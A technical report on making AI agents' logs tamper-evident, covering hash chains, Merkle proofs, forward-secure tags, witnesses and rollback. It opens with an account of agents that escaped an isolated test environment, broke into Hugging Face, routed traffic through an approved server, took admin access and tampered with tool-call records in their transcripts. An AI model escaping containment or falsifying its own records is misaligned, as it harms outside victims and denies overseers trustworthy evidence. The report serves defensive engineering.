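In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment meant to be isolated. Some of the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators at both companies, and outside researchers, then had to reconstruct what the agents had done from records that weren't designed for that purpose.

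Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July before anyone had identified the source of the attack, describes analysing "the full attacker action log" of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face published a more detailed timeline on 27 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). An excerpt in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) is worded more carefully, giving about 17,600 actions "that we were able to recover". That count is a minimum, because an unknown number of actions may have left no recoverable trace.

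Most of this evidence came from the attacker's side. Hugging Face recovered the agent's logs from a code sandbox (a closed environment for running programs) that the agent used during the attack, and matched them with logs from its own platform. The agent had encrypted many of the payloads. Investigators deciphered most of them with an openly available AI model on their own machines, because commercial models refused to process the attack data.

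OpenAI had other records, including the agents' transcripts and the contents of an internal server for software packages. The agents had used this server as a message board and to reach the internet. Their connections went through a service they were allowed to use, which shows the weakness of relying on one approved gateway. Before the main incident, many agents had also shared one credential for the server, which would make it harder to tell which agent made a request.

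OpenAI and Hugging Face had each been investigating part of the same event, and OpenAI connected the two investigations by comparing records. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

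Even good records would have needed someone to read them. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running. OpenAI has since begun adding sensors to the host machines, which should provide evidence from outside the agents' environment.

Three outside researchers, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the records they received and test how complete they were. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files.

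Their first set of about 285 transcripts was badly incomplete. To test it, they randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Of the 15 messages related to the attack, they could trace only three. OpenAI later traced six of the 15. Both results have a wide margin of error because there were so few messages, but OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 attack-related messages and traced 25%. Allowing for missed matches, it estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the activity.

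OpenAI then searched for transcripts that mentioned the message board and supplied a much larger set. After another round of tracing, Wijk and colleagues estimated that the agents in this set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts held a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most of the original shortfall was a failure of copy completeness, since OpenAI had the other transcripts but hadn't yet handed them over. The researchers could measure the shortfall only because they had a second record to sample from.

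The remaining gaps were harder to fill. Resetting a container (the isolated environment an agent ran in) returned the agent to an earlier state and erased the most recent activity from its transcript. A recorder that sent each entry to separate storage would have kept that activity. Some transcripts also appeared to end early. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the researchers estimated when each occurred and checked their method against the exact times of 20 tool calls that OpenAI retrieved.

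Tracing messages can't find an agent that never posted any. The board was also a weak record to check against, because the agents wrote it themselves and some communicated elsewhere. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted the board, and OpenAI didn't copy the board's contents until the next day. The researchers found no successful deletions but could not rule them out.

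At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that agents had tampered with, and some of these transcripts showed commands that had never run. The agents had gained control of software that carried out their tool calls, and the transcripts recorded whatever that software returned. The examples the researchers found were small tests and easy to recognise, but they note that they might have missed more skilful tampering. Signing or hashing the transcripts afterwards would have preserved the false entries, because these methods detect only later changes.

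OpenAI's report, by contrast, says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. Both accounts could be true if the graders and monitors used a different record from the transcripts given to the researchers, or if OpenAI hadn't observed the same attempts. Otherwise they conflict, and the researchers' account is more specific because it includes a count and examples of altered outputs.

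The researchers also had so much data that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the researchers say they could not rule out that it had misled them.

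## Chaining entries and proving that the log has only grown

After receiving an event, the recorder must store it so that any later change to the log is detectable. This requires a fixed way of writing each entry as bytes, a hash that depends on every entry, and a signature on that hash. Engineers developed these techniques for system logs and website certificates, but they apply equally to an agent's log because a hash function accepts any bytes.

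### Writing the same entry as the same bytes

Two programs can write one entry in different ways and so get different hashes for it. Suppose the recorder writes the payment in m5 as

`{"payee":"Supplier A","amount":11800}`

The auditor's software loads this line into a database and later exports it as

`{"amount": 11800.0, "payee": "Supplier A"}`

Both lines describe the same payment, but the second has its fields in a different order, extra spaces, and a decimal point in the amount. SHA-256 therefore gives two unrelated hashes, and the auditor gets the same warning as if someone had edited the payment.

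A canonical encoding prevents this by allowing only one way to write each value. JCS, the canonical form of JSON in Sharif's draft, sorts fields by name, removes the spaces between them and writes every number by a single rule. It turns both lines above into

`{"amount":11800,"payee":"Supplier A"}`

CBOR is a binary format for the same kinds of data. Its standard, RFC 8949, includes rules for deterministic encoding. A program following them writes each number and length in its shortest form and sorts the fields by their encoded bytes. An earlier standard sorted some fields differently, so the log's documentation should state which rules the recorder follows.

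Neither encoding removes every ambiguity. Deterministic CBOR still encodes the integer 11800 and the decimal number 11800.0 differently unless the application chooses one. JCS doesn't change the content of text fields, so it encodes "09:00Z" and "09:00+00:00" differently although they are the same time. It can also lose digits in numbers above about nine quadrillion. Zhang's PunkGo records time as a count of nanoseconds since 1970, which is already larger than that, so such counts should be written as text in JCS.

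Software upgrades can cause many more false alarms. Suppose a new version of the vendor's software adds a currency field and fills in "EUR" for all the old entries. The added information is true, but it changes the bytes of every old entry, so the verifier reports that someone has altered the whole log. A real edit to m5 would be lost among the false alarms, and staff might start to ignore the warnings.

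It is safer for the recorder to store the exact bytes it hashed and never rewrite them. Each entry can include the version number of its format, and software can convert old entries to the new format for display only. If a verifier doesn't recognise an entry's version, it should report an unrecognised version rather than an alteration.

### The hash chain

The simplest structure that covers a whole log is a hash chain. The recorder computes

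c(i) = H(c(i−1) || m(i))

where H is the hash function, m(i) is entry i, and || means that the recorder joins two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from an agreed value, such as a row of zeros. The last hash, c7, depends on all eight entries and their order.

Suppose the vendor emailed c7 to the customer on the day the agent wrote m7. The auditor can now recompute the chain from the vendor's copy of the log and compare the result with the customer's c7. An edit to m5 changes c5, and therefore c6 and c7. Deleting an entry, inserting one or swapping two also changes c7, and a copy that stops at m4 produces c4 instead. The comparison shows that something is wrong but not where, so the auditor would need some of the earlier hashes to find the first bad entry.

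If nobody outside the vendor holds a hash, the vendor can rebuild the chain, as it can with Sharif's format. After removing m5, it recomputes the hash for m6 as H(c4 || m6), then the hash for m7, and the remaining seven entries form a valid chain. A laptop can compute more than a million short hashes per second, so the vendor could rebuild months of entries almost instantly. The chain protects only the entries up to the last hash that someone outside the vendor received.

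A hash chain also makes it inefficient to check a single entry. To show that m5 belongs to the log with final hash c7, the vendor has to supply c4, m6 and m7. In a longer log, an arbitrator checking one payment might receive thousands of unrelated entries, some of them confidential. Checking that the log has only grown since an earlier hash requires every entry added since then. Crosby and Wallach (2009) conclude in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that hash chains are practical only for small volumes or for auditors who receive every entry anyway.

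### The Merkle tree

A Merkle tree hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash, the root, remains. Certificate Transparency uses such trees for public logs of website certificates, so that a site's owner can notice a certificate that someone else obtained for the site. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, RFC 9162) gives the current definition and notes that the mechanism could log any binary data. It replaced RFC 6962 but kept the same tree.

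The tree uses one formula for an entry, or leaf, and another for a node that joins two hashes:

leaf = H(0x00 || entry)

node = H(0x01 || left || right)

Here 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values zero and one. In the example, h5 is the leaf hash of m5, h45 is the node above h4 and h5, and h03 covers m0 to m3.

```
                    h07 (root)
               /                \
           h03                    h47
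         /     \                /     \
      h01       h23          h45       h67
     /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
    h0   h1   h2   h3      h4   h5   h6   h7
    |    |    |    |       |    |    |    |
    m0   m1   m2   m3      m4   m5   m6   m7
```

When the number of entries isn't a power of two, the left subtree holds the largest power of two below that number. Six entries split into four and two, and the root is H(0x01 || h03 || h45). The number of entries alone determines the shape of the tree.

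The two prefixes prevent someone from passing off an entry as a node. Suppose a log had no prefixes and supplier B wanted to plant a false quote, f. Supplier B sends the agent a 64-byte file consisting of H(f) followed by 32 arbitrary bytes, r. The recorder logs the file as an ordinary entry with the hash H(H(f) || r). But that is also the hash of a node whose left child is the entry f and whose right child has the hash r. Supplier B could therefore "prove" that the log contains f, although the recorder never logged it.

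With prefixes, the recorder adds the byte 0x00 before the file and hashes the result, while the false proof needs the hash of an input that starts with 0x01. Supplier B would have to find two different inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible. A verifier that knows the size of the log would also detect the extra step in the false proof, but the prefixes work even if the verifier doesn't check for it.

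### Proving that m5 is in the log

At the end of the week, the vendor signs a head containing the log's size, 8, and its root, h07. The auditor, who has this head, receives m5 from the vendor and wants to check whether it is the sixth entry in the log.

The vendor supplies the inclusion proof [h4, h67, h03]. The auditor then computes four hashes:

1. h5 = H(0x00 || m5)
2. h45 = H(0x01 || h4 || h5)
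3. h47 = H(0x01 || h45 || h67)
4. root = H(0x01 || h03 || h47)

If the result equals the signed root, m5 is in the log. If the vendor has added words about the finance manager's approval since signing the head, step 1 gives a different h5 and the result doesn't match. To hide the change, the vendor would have to find other values for h4, h67 and h03 that still produce the signed root, which is infeasible.

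The proof also confirms the entry's position. Entry m5 is at position 5, which is 101 in binary. The auditor reads the digits from right to left, placing each supplied hash on the left for a 1 and on the right for a 0. So h4 goes on the left, h67 on the right and h03 on the left. Logs whose size isn't a power of two need an extra rule for entries near the right-hand edge, which Laurie and colleagues include in their verification procedure.

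The auditor learns nothing about the other seven entries beyond a few hashes. But one of those hashes, h4, is the hash of a single entry, so an auditor who can guess the exact text of m4 can confirm the guess. Including a random value in each entry, such as the random record identifier in Sharif's format, prevents this.

Operators of certificate logs also issue a receipt as soon as they accept an entry, promising to add it to the tree. Anyone who keeps the receipt can later demand an inclusion proof. If the log's operator can't supply one, the receipt is evidence that the operator broke its promise. The customer could get the same protection by requiring its payment system to keep a signed receipt from the vendor's recorder for every payment.

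### Proving that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof covers one entry under one head. The customer also wants to know whether the vendor rewrote the log after issuing one head and before issuing another. Suppose the customer received a head of size 6 after the payment and a head of size 8 at the end of the week.

The vendor supplies the consistency proof [h45, h67, h03], and the customer uses it to recompute both roots. The old one needs only two of the hashes:

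old root = H(0x01 || h03 || h45)

The new one needs all three:

h47 = H(0x01 || h45 || h67)

new root = H(0x01 || h03 || h47)

If both results match the signed heads, the first six entries are the same in both logs, because both calculations use h03 and h45, which together determine m0 to m5 and their order. The new log adds only the two entries under h67.

Suppose the vendor deleted m5 after sending the first head, moved m6 and m7 up and added another entry to bring the log back to eight. The fifth and sixth entries are now m4 and m6, so the node above them has a different hash. The vendor needs h45 to reproduce the old root and the new hash to reproduce the new root, but a valid proof uses the same value in both calculations. The customer can take the two signed heads to an arbitrator and ask the vendor to produce a valid proof there.

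The length of a consistency proof depends on the log's old and new sizes. From size 4 to size 8, the proof is [h47], because the customer already has h03 as the old root. From size 3 to size 8, the vendor must send four hashes. Laurie and colleagues put the maximum at log₂(n), rounded up, plus one, where n is the new size. Crosby and Wallach point out that the customer can discard the old head after checking a proof.

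Neither kind of proof shows that a particular copy contains every entry. To check this, the auditor has to hash all the entries in the copy, build the tree and compare its root with the signed head. A match at size 8 means the copy has exactly the eight entries that the head covers. A missing entry would change the root, even if the vendor had renumbered the rest. The auditor has to read the whole log but needs little working memory, because they can merge each pair of hashes as soon as both are available.

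### Why the log must commit to its size

Some Merkle trees handle an odd number of hashes by using the last one twice. Bitcoin's tree does this, which caused the security flaw CVE-2012-2459. For the list [a, b, c], the program pairs a with b and c with itself. The list [a, b, c, c] produces the same pairs and therefore the same root.

In Bitcoin, this meant an attacker could take a valid block of transactions and repeat some of them without changing the block's hash. A computer that received the altered block first would reject it as invalid and store its hash. It could then reject the genuine block, which has the same hash, and fall out of sync with the rest of the network. Bitcoin's software now checks for repeated hashes of this kind.

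The same method could create a false second payment in an agent's log. Suppose the log has six entries, m0 to m5. The leaves form three pairs, with the hashes h01, h23 and h45, and the program repeats h45 to make a fourth hash. A log of eight entries that ends m4, m5, m4, m5 therefore has the same root. The vendor could show the auditor the longer log and claim that the customer had ordered and paid for the pumps twice.

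A signed head that includes the size prevents this. If the vendor signed a head for six entries, the auditor will reject a list of eight even though the roots match. An inclusion proof for the supposed second payment also fails, because its position is 7 and a log of six entries has no position beyond 5. The signature has to cover the size and the root together, because the vendor could later change a size that it sent separately.

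The tree in RFC 9162 avoids the flaw in a second way, because it never duplicates a hash. For three entries, the last leaf joins the node for the first two directly:

root of [a, b, c] = H(0x01 || ab || c)

root of [a, b, c, c] = H(0x01 || ab || H(0x01 || c || c))

In these formulas, a, b and c are the leaf hashes, and ab is the node above a and b. The two roots differ. A signed size is still useful with this tree because the verifier needs the size to work out the tree's shape. The signed size matters more in a design that duplicates the last leaf, as Bindschaedler and colleagues say Agent Flight Recorder does.

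### What the proofs cost

An inclusion proof contains about one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds one level. A million entries need 20 levels, so a proof has at most 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. With a hash chain, a proof needs a hash for every later entry, which on average means hashes for half the entries in the log.

| Entries in the log | Hash chain, on average | Merkle inclusion proof, at most |
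|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 hashes, 160 kB | 14 hashes, 448 bytes |
| 1 million | 500,000 hashes, 16 MB | 20 hashes, 640 bytes |
| 1 billion | 500 million hashes, 16 GB | 30 hashes, 960 bytes |

Zhang measured proofs of 448 bytes in PunkGo at 10,000 entries, which agrees with the calculation.

Crosby and Wallach tested a very similar tree on a much larger log. They collected four million events from thirteen university servers over 106 hours and replayed them 20 times to make a log of 80 million events. A proof for a randomly chosen event took 3,100 bytes on average, while a hash chain would have needed about 800 MB. Their proofs are longer than you would expect from the table because they also include the path to the newest event, and each node carries extra data that makes the log searchable.

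Their program added 1,750 events per second on one processor core, including a signature for each event. Signing took 83.3% of the processor time, so they estimated that moving it to another machine would raise the rate to 10,500. They also proposed signing less often when the log is busy, and estimated 17,000 events per second with one signature for every 16 events. The computer was built before 2010, and the program used SHA-1 and short signature keys that are no longer considered safe, so the figures are only a rough guide to a modern system. But the servers in the test produced ten events per second on average, and a purchasing agent would probably produce fewer.

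The program could generate 8,600 proofs per second for recent events, which were still in the computer's memory, but only 32 per second for events from anywhere in the log, because it had to fetch data from different parts of a disk. An auditor who wants to sample thousands of old entries may therefore have to wait, though modern drives would shorten the delay. The tree also took up 13.6 GB, nearly as much as the 14 GB of events.

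Maniatis and Baker earlier tried to speed up hash chains with shortcut links that skip over many entries. Crosby and Wallach object that an auditor can't trust a shortcut before checking that it agrees with the entries it skips, so an auditor new to the log would still have to read all of it. A Merkle tree has only one path from an entry to the root, so the auditor doesn't have to check that different paths agree.

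Proofs protect a log only if someone asks for them. If the vendor knows that nobody will check a particular head, it can change the entries under that head without being caught. Checking heads at random saves customers work and is effective against frequent tampering. If a customer checks one head in ten and the vendor tampers with 30 heads, the chance that all 30 go undetected is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. But a vendor that needs to change only one payment goes undetected nine times out of ten, so a customer worried about one large payment should check every head. This is practical because each proof is only a few hundred bytes.

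### Protecting old entries from a later break-in

Besides the vendor, an outside intruder or an agent might tamper with the log by gaining control of the machine running the recorder. If either finds the signing key there, it can rewrite and re-sign every entry made since a head was last sent off-site.

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, limit the damage by changing the key after every entry. Their method uses a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that a person can create or check only with a secret key. At the start, the recorder shares a first key, A(0), with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry j it then takes four steps:

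1. It extends a hash chain: Y(j) = H(Y(j−1) || m(j)).
2. It computes a tag with the current key: Z(j) = MAC(A(j), Y(j)).
3. It computes the next key: A(j+1) = H(A(j)).
4. It permanently erases A(j).

A hash function works in only one direction, so nobody can calculate an old key from a newer one. An intruder that breaks in after the recorder has written m6 finds only A(7), but it would need A(5) to make a valid tag for an altered m5. The trusted machine still has A(0), so it can compute every later key and check every tag. In the full design, the recorder also encrypts each entry with a key derived from A(j), so the intruder can't read old entries either.

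This property is called forward security. Bellare and Yee (2001) applied the same idea to access logs in a paper whose first version also dates from 1998.

Forward security doesn't protect entries written after a break-in, because the intruder then controls the recorder and its keys. An entry is also exposed if the intruder arrives before the recorder has erased that entry's key. Schneier and Kelsey say that a recorder with a fast, reliable connection should send each entry to the trusted machine at once. Their method is for machines that can connect only occasionally, and how often a machine should connect depends on how often its owner expects a break-in. Most agents need a network connection to reach their model, so their recorders could usually send entries immediately.

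The trusted machine also confirms receiving the first key, and the recorder logs the confirmation. An intruder therefore can't delete an entire log and claim that it never existed. In Sharif's format, the same registration step would make it harder to withhold a whole session.

Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, identify two weaknesses in this method. The more serious one is that an intruder can delete the newest entries, which are likely to include traces of the break-in. If the intruder deletes m5, m6 and m7, the tags on m0 to m4 are still valid, and the trusted machine can't detect that more entries existed. Schneier and Kelsey partly anticipated this by having the recorder write a final entry when it closes the log. An intruder who cuts off the end can't forge that entry, but its absence may also mean that the machine crashed.

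Their other attack works when a reviewer has only the latest tag checked. Schneier and Kelsey have the reviewer recompute the hash chain and send only that tag to the trusted machine, arguing that if the tag on the latest hash is valid, all the earlier entries are too. But an intruder who holds A(7) can edit m5, recompute the chain and let the recorder add a valid tag for m7. The old tags on m5 and m6 no longer match, but nobody checks them. The reviewer would accept the altered log until the trusted machine received the whole log and checked every tag.

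Ma and Tsudik propose combining all the tags into one. After each entry, the recorder merges the new tag into the combined tag and erases the separate copy. An intruder who wants to cut the log back to m4 would need the combined tag for m0 to m4, which no longer exists and is infeasible to recover. However, checking one entry then requires checking them all. If the recorder keeps the separate tags so that entries can be checked individually, the intruder can use them to build a combined tag for the shortened log, unless the designers add a further safeguard.

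Frequent signed heads are a simpler defence for an agent that is always online. If the customer holds a head of size 8, an intruder can't shorten the log to five entries or alter any of the eight unnoticed. Forward-secure tags are then useful for entries written since the last head, preventing edits but not the removal of the newest entries. The tags add little if the operator sends a head every minute, but sending one each night could leave a full day of entries at risk.

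A dishonest vendor can defeat forward security, because the method requires the recorder to erase its old keys and the customer can't see whether it does. A vendor that keeps A(0) can recompute every key and forge the entire log. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a message in which Kelsey acknowledged that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". Hardware attestation could provide some evidence that the recorder runs code that erases its keys.

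### Where to keep the keys

The signing key belongs with the recorder, under an account the agent can't use and preferably on another machine.

A hardware security module, a device that signs data without ever releasing the key, gives stronger protection. It prevents an intruder from stealing the key, but one who controls the recorder can still get the device to sign a false head. The signing service should therefore store the last size and root it signed, and require a consistency proof before signing the next head. An intruder who controls the recorder could then add false entries but couldn't get a signature on a log with m5 removed. Separating the signer from the recorder is easy because, as Crosby and Wallach note, the signer needs only the root and nothing else in the log depends on the signature.

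The choice between MACs and signatures affects who can use the log as evidence. Anyone who can check a MAC can also create one, because both tasks use the same key. If the vendor and customer share a MAC key, an arbitrator can't tell which of them wrote a disputed entry. A digital signature avoids this, because checking it takes only the public key. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) uses signatures to separate writing a log from verifying it, while keeping forward security.

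If a vendor has to convince a customer with a MAC-based log, the vendor shouldn't run the trusted machine that holds A(0). A third party could run it, but the customer would then depend on that party to check any entry. Signatures are more practical for most customers.

The vendor also needs to replace its keys from time to time. It can sign each new public key with the old private key and record the change in the log, so the customer can follow the sequence of keys. The customer should keep the old public keys, since it needs them to check old heads. It should also get the first public key by a trustworthy route, such as in the signed contract, before any dispute begins.

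Someone who steals a private key can sign heads with any date. The signature on an old head then proves little by itself, and the customer can rely only on heads that it or another outsider received before the theft. The proofs also do not stop the vendor from giving the customer and the auditor different heads of size 8, because the vendor can supply valid proofs for both. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator can deceive people this way, but their standard does not specify a remedy.

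## Comparing copies held by different parties

Suppose the vendor forks the purchasing agent's log, so that m5 includes the finance manager's approval in the customer's version but not in the auditor's. The vendor signs two heads of size 8, one with the root h07 for the customer and one with a different root, h07′, for the auditor.

Each party can run every check on its own copy without finding a problem. But the two signed heads together prove that the log has forked, because a log of eight entries has only one root. Anyone with the vendor's public key can check both signatures, so an arbitrator doesn't have to trust the customer or the auditor. The vendor could still claim that someone stole its key. Also, nobody will discover the fork until one person has both heads.

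The comparison takes an extra step if the heads differ in size. Suppose the customer's head covers six entries and the auditor's covers eight. The auditor can compute the root of the first six entries in its own copy and compare it with the root in the customer's head. If the roots don't match, the auditor's entries and the two heads prove the fork. Someone who holds no entries has to ask the vendor for a consistency proof. If the vendor doesn't answer, that doesn't prove a fork, because its server may just be broken.

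A signed head is only about 100 bytes, so the customer and auditor can easily exchange every head by email. They shouldn't use a channel the vendor controls, because the vendor could replace each head with one that matches the recipient's copy.

### Fork consistency

Researchers first studied this problem for file servers. In *Building secure file systems out of Byzantine storage*, Mazières and Shasha (2002) accept that users of an untrusted server can't always detect misbehaviour at once, and define a weaker guarantee called fork consistency. If the server hides even one user's change from another user, the two will never see each other's changes again. They can then discover the fork by talking to each other.

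Li, Krohn and colleagues (2004), in *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)*, describe a working file system with this property. In the simplest version of their design, users sign the whole history of the file system each time they read or change a file. Suppose Alice and Bob have both seen the same three operations:

1. Alice changes a file and signs a history of four operations, ending with her change.
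2. The server's operator hides her change and gives Bob the history of three.
3. Bob reads the old version of the file and signs a different history of four, ending with his read.

Neither history is now the beginning of the other. Bob's software checks that his last operation appears in any history it receives, and Alice's does the same for hers. The operator must therefore keep the two histories apart permanently. If it ever shows Bob a later operation by Alice, he receives her signature on a history that conflicts with his own.

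Sending the whole history each time would be too slow, so in the practical version users sign a hash of their files together with a list of version numbers, one for each user. After a fork, Alice's list might be "Alice 3, Bob 1" and Bob's "Alice 2, Bob 2". Alice's list has the higher number for Alice and Bob's has the higher number for Bob, which can't happen if all the operations belong to one sequence.

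Fork consistency doesn't help if Alice changes a file and disconnects before Bob connects, and Bob doesn't know that she was there. The operator can then discard her change unnoticed. Li and colleagues consider this unavoidable unless some trusted party is online. They suggest a small trusted machine that updates one file every five seconds. Two users who both see its latest update know that nobody separated their histories more than five seconds ago.

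An agent's log is easier to fork than a SUNDR file system because the customer and auditor only read it, so they leave no signatures in it that could expose a conflict. The customer could change this by countersigning every head and requiring the vendor to add each countersignature to the log. To show the auditor a different version, the vendor would then have to omit all the countersignatures, since they cover roots that don't match that version. An auditor who knew that the customer signed every evening would notice that they were missing.

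### Witnesses

Exchanging heads works if the holders know each other and start before a dispute. A regulator who arrives after an incident has no old heads to exchange. A witness can fill this gap if it countersigns each head only after checking that the head extends the last one it signed for that log.

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, an open specification, sets out the procedure. The vendor sends its new head, the size of the last head the witness signed, and a consistency proof between the two. The witness then takes these steps:

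1. It checks the vendor's signature on the new head.
2. It checks that the old size matches its own record.
3. It checks the consistency proof.
4. If the old and new sizes are equal, it checks that the roots are identical.
5. It stores the new head and returns a dated countersignature.

A witness that has signed h07 will therefore refuse h07′, and it may keep the rejected request as evidence. The witness has to compare and store each head in a single operation. Otherwise, if two requests arrive together, it could sign a larger head, then sign a smaller one and record the smaller as the latest.

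One countersignature shows only that this witness saw no fork, as a contributor explains in a mailing-list thread from Sigsum (2022), a project that develops such logs. The vendor could show h07 to one witness and h07′ to another. To prevent this, the customer and auditor can agree on a list of n witnesses and accept a head only if at least k of them have signed it. The number of witnesses that must then have signed both branches of a fork is at least

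2k − n

Two groups of k witnesses drawn from the same n must share at least 2k − n members, because the groups have 2k places and only n witnesses to fill them. With five witnesses, at least one must sign both branches if the threshold is three, and at least three must if it is four. An honest witness never signs both, so the vendor would have to corrupt that many. But the higher threshold makes the log less reliable, because the vendor can't get a valid head if two witnesses are offline. With a threshold of three, it would take three failures to stop the log.

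The parties can also use different thresholds. If one requires signatures from *a* of the *n* witnesses and another requires *b*, the two sets of signers share at least *a* + *b* − *n* witnesses. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, which describes a public service for looking up encryption keys, gives an example with ten witnesses. If ordinary users accept three signatures, the people who monitor the log for false entries need eight to guarantee one shared witness, since 3 + 8 − 10 = 1.

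The formula is useful only if the witnesses are independent of the vendor. Valsorda's service requires signatures from two of three witnesses, which are run by Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad, and Geomys. The formula guarantees that any two pairs of signers share at least one witness, but that witness could be Geomys, which also runs the service. If Geomys wanted to fork the log, its witness could sign both branches while Google and Mullvad each honestly signed a different one. The service is a demonstration on a list of test logs, but an agent vendor could offer its customers the same arrangement.

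*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, gives no weight to a witness run by the log's owner and calls it a replica. The draft is for private logs, which suits agents that handle confidential data. Only the signed heads leave the vendor, and they reveal how many entries the log holds and how often the vendor signs. Vendors that publish heads must declare a maximum interval between them, so that witnesses can notice a missing one. They also must not describe entries added since the last witnessed head as witnessed.

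Mih recommends that witnesses keep every head they receive, but the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* requires them to keep only the latest. A regulator investigating an old payment would need the older heads too. The witnesses couldn't supply a missing m5, because they never received any entries. They also can't show that this is the vendor's only log. The vendor could open a second log under another name for the auditor, and every witness could honestly sign both. The contract should therefore identify the log by name and key.

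Halo-record's witness, which keeps only a count and the latest hash, gives weaker protection. Help Net Security notes that a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to a customer, and reports that the developer plans to fund the project by hosting an independent one. But even an independent witness can't reject a fork, because checking that one head follows from another requires the records between them, which the witness doesn't receive. It would accept a head from one branch on Monday and a head from the other on Tuesday, and the conflict would show only when someone compared a full copy of the log with both heads.

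Public witnesses exist, but few organisations run them. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians hold 15 dedicated devices called ArmoredWitness. TrustFabric operates them all, so they don't count as 15 independent parties. In April 2026, Transparency.dev offered test witnesses but was still preparing its production witness. A customer that needs a witness now could ask its auditor, its insurer or an industry association to run one. Each witness stores only one head per log, and Valsorda found that collecting the signatures added less than a second.

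### Rollback

Comparing heads doesn't expose a rollback. If the vendor presents the genuine head for m0 to m4 as the latest, it is still consistent with the head for all eight entries.

If heads are dated, the auditor can reject any that are too old. The vendor then has to sign a new head at regular intervals, even if the agent has done nothing, so that an honest head is always recent. A dishonest vendor can still put today's date on an old root. The dates on the witnesses' countersignatures are more reliable, because an honest witness that has signed a head of size 8 won't sign a head of size 5 afterwards. The overlap formula also applies here. If k of the n witnesses signed the newer head and the auditor requires k recent signatures, at least 2k − n witnesses would have to sign the older head after the newer one for the auditor to accept it.

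Checking the date of a log's head is easy to forget. Valsorda's service publishes a new head at least once a day. The first version of the monitoring software didn't check the dates, so the operator could have hidden new entries by serving an old head. Valsorda fixed this with about 15 lines of code.

Rollback can also deceive the agent itself. Suppose someone restarts the purchasing agent with its memory store as it was after m4. The agent finds an order with no recorded payment and pays the €11,800 again. Every entry in the restored store is genuine, so checking hashes and signatures won't prevent the second payment.

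Running the agent in a hardware-protected environment doesn't solve this by itself. The protected program has to save its state on an ordinary disk. Encryption stops the disk's owner from reading or editing the file, but the owner can still return an older version. *Chimera* (2026) describes this danger for computers that vote on the next entry in a shared ledger, where a computer may vote again if someone rolls it back to a point before its vote.

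A trusted counter, which hardware can raise but never lower, can detect this. The program raises the counter each time it saves its state and writes the new value in the protected file. When it restarts, it compares the value in the file with the counter. In the example, the file saved after m4 contains the value 5 but the counter has reached 8, so the program stops. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) uses this method for small networked devices.

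Operators sometimes have good reason to restore an old memory store, for instance after an attacker has planted false entries. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) allows this by saving the old contents as a new state with a higher counter value. An authorised restoration therefore adds to the history, and the program still rejects the old file if someone supplies it without permission. The security proof assumes that the counter and the saved state always change together. If power failed between the two updates, the program could reject its own latest state.

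Trusted hardware can also prevent forks. *Attested Append-Only Memory* (A2M; Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) proposes putting a small append-only log in a trusted part of the machine. Once the vendor has stored a head at position 8, it can't store a different one there, so it can't give the customer and auditor conflicting proofs for that position. To rule out an old answer, the auditor can send a random number for the trusted part to sign along with the latest entry.

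A2M also strengthens systems in which several computers vote on the next entry. These can normally tolerate arbitrary behaviour by at most a third of the computers. Zhang reports that A2M raises this limit to half and slows the system by about 4%. If an agent vendor used A2M, its customers would have to trust the hardware's maker. They would also have to agree on which device to accept, because a vendor with two devices could keep a different log on each.

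### Anchoring the root

An anchor is a root published where the log's owner can't later change it. A newspaper advertisement would do, but recent proposals mostly use public blockchains. In Agent Flight Recorder, Bindschaedler and colleagues divide the log into epochs, which in their main configuration contain 100 events each. The recorder builds a Merkle tree for each epoch and combines its root with the result from the previous epoch:

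R(t) = H(M(t) || R(t−1))

Here M(t) is the Merkle root of epoch t, and R(t) is the epoch root published on the blockchain. Each anchor on the blockchain also stores a pointer to the previous epoch root, the sender's address, the epoch number and the time. To check m5, the auditor follows its inclusion proof up to M(t), computes R(t) and compares it with the published value. The auditor then checks that each anchor points to the one before it, which exposes a missing epoch.

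All event data stays off the blockchain. The tree covers short records that contain a hash of each event's content. The vendor stores the content separately and can encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive only those three keys.

The paper compares five ways of protecting the root:

| Method | What the verifier must trust | What the parties must agree on beforehand | Who can verify | Cost per event | Survives if the operator fails |
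|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | The operator | Not applicable | The operator | None | No |
| Signed digest | The signing key | How to identify the signer | Anyone with the public key | Negligible | If the operator delivered it |
| Transparency log | The log's operator | Which log to use | Anyone with the proof | Low | If someone has copied it |
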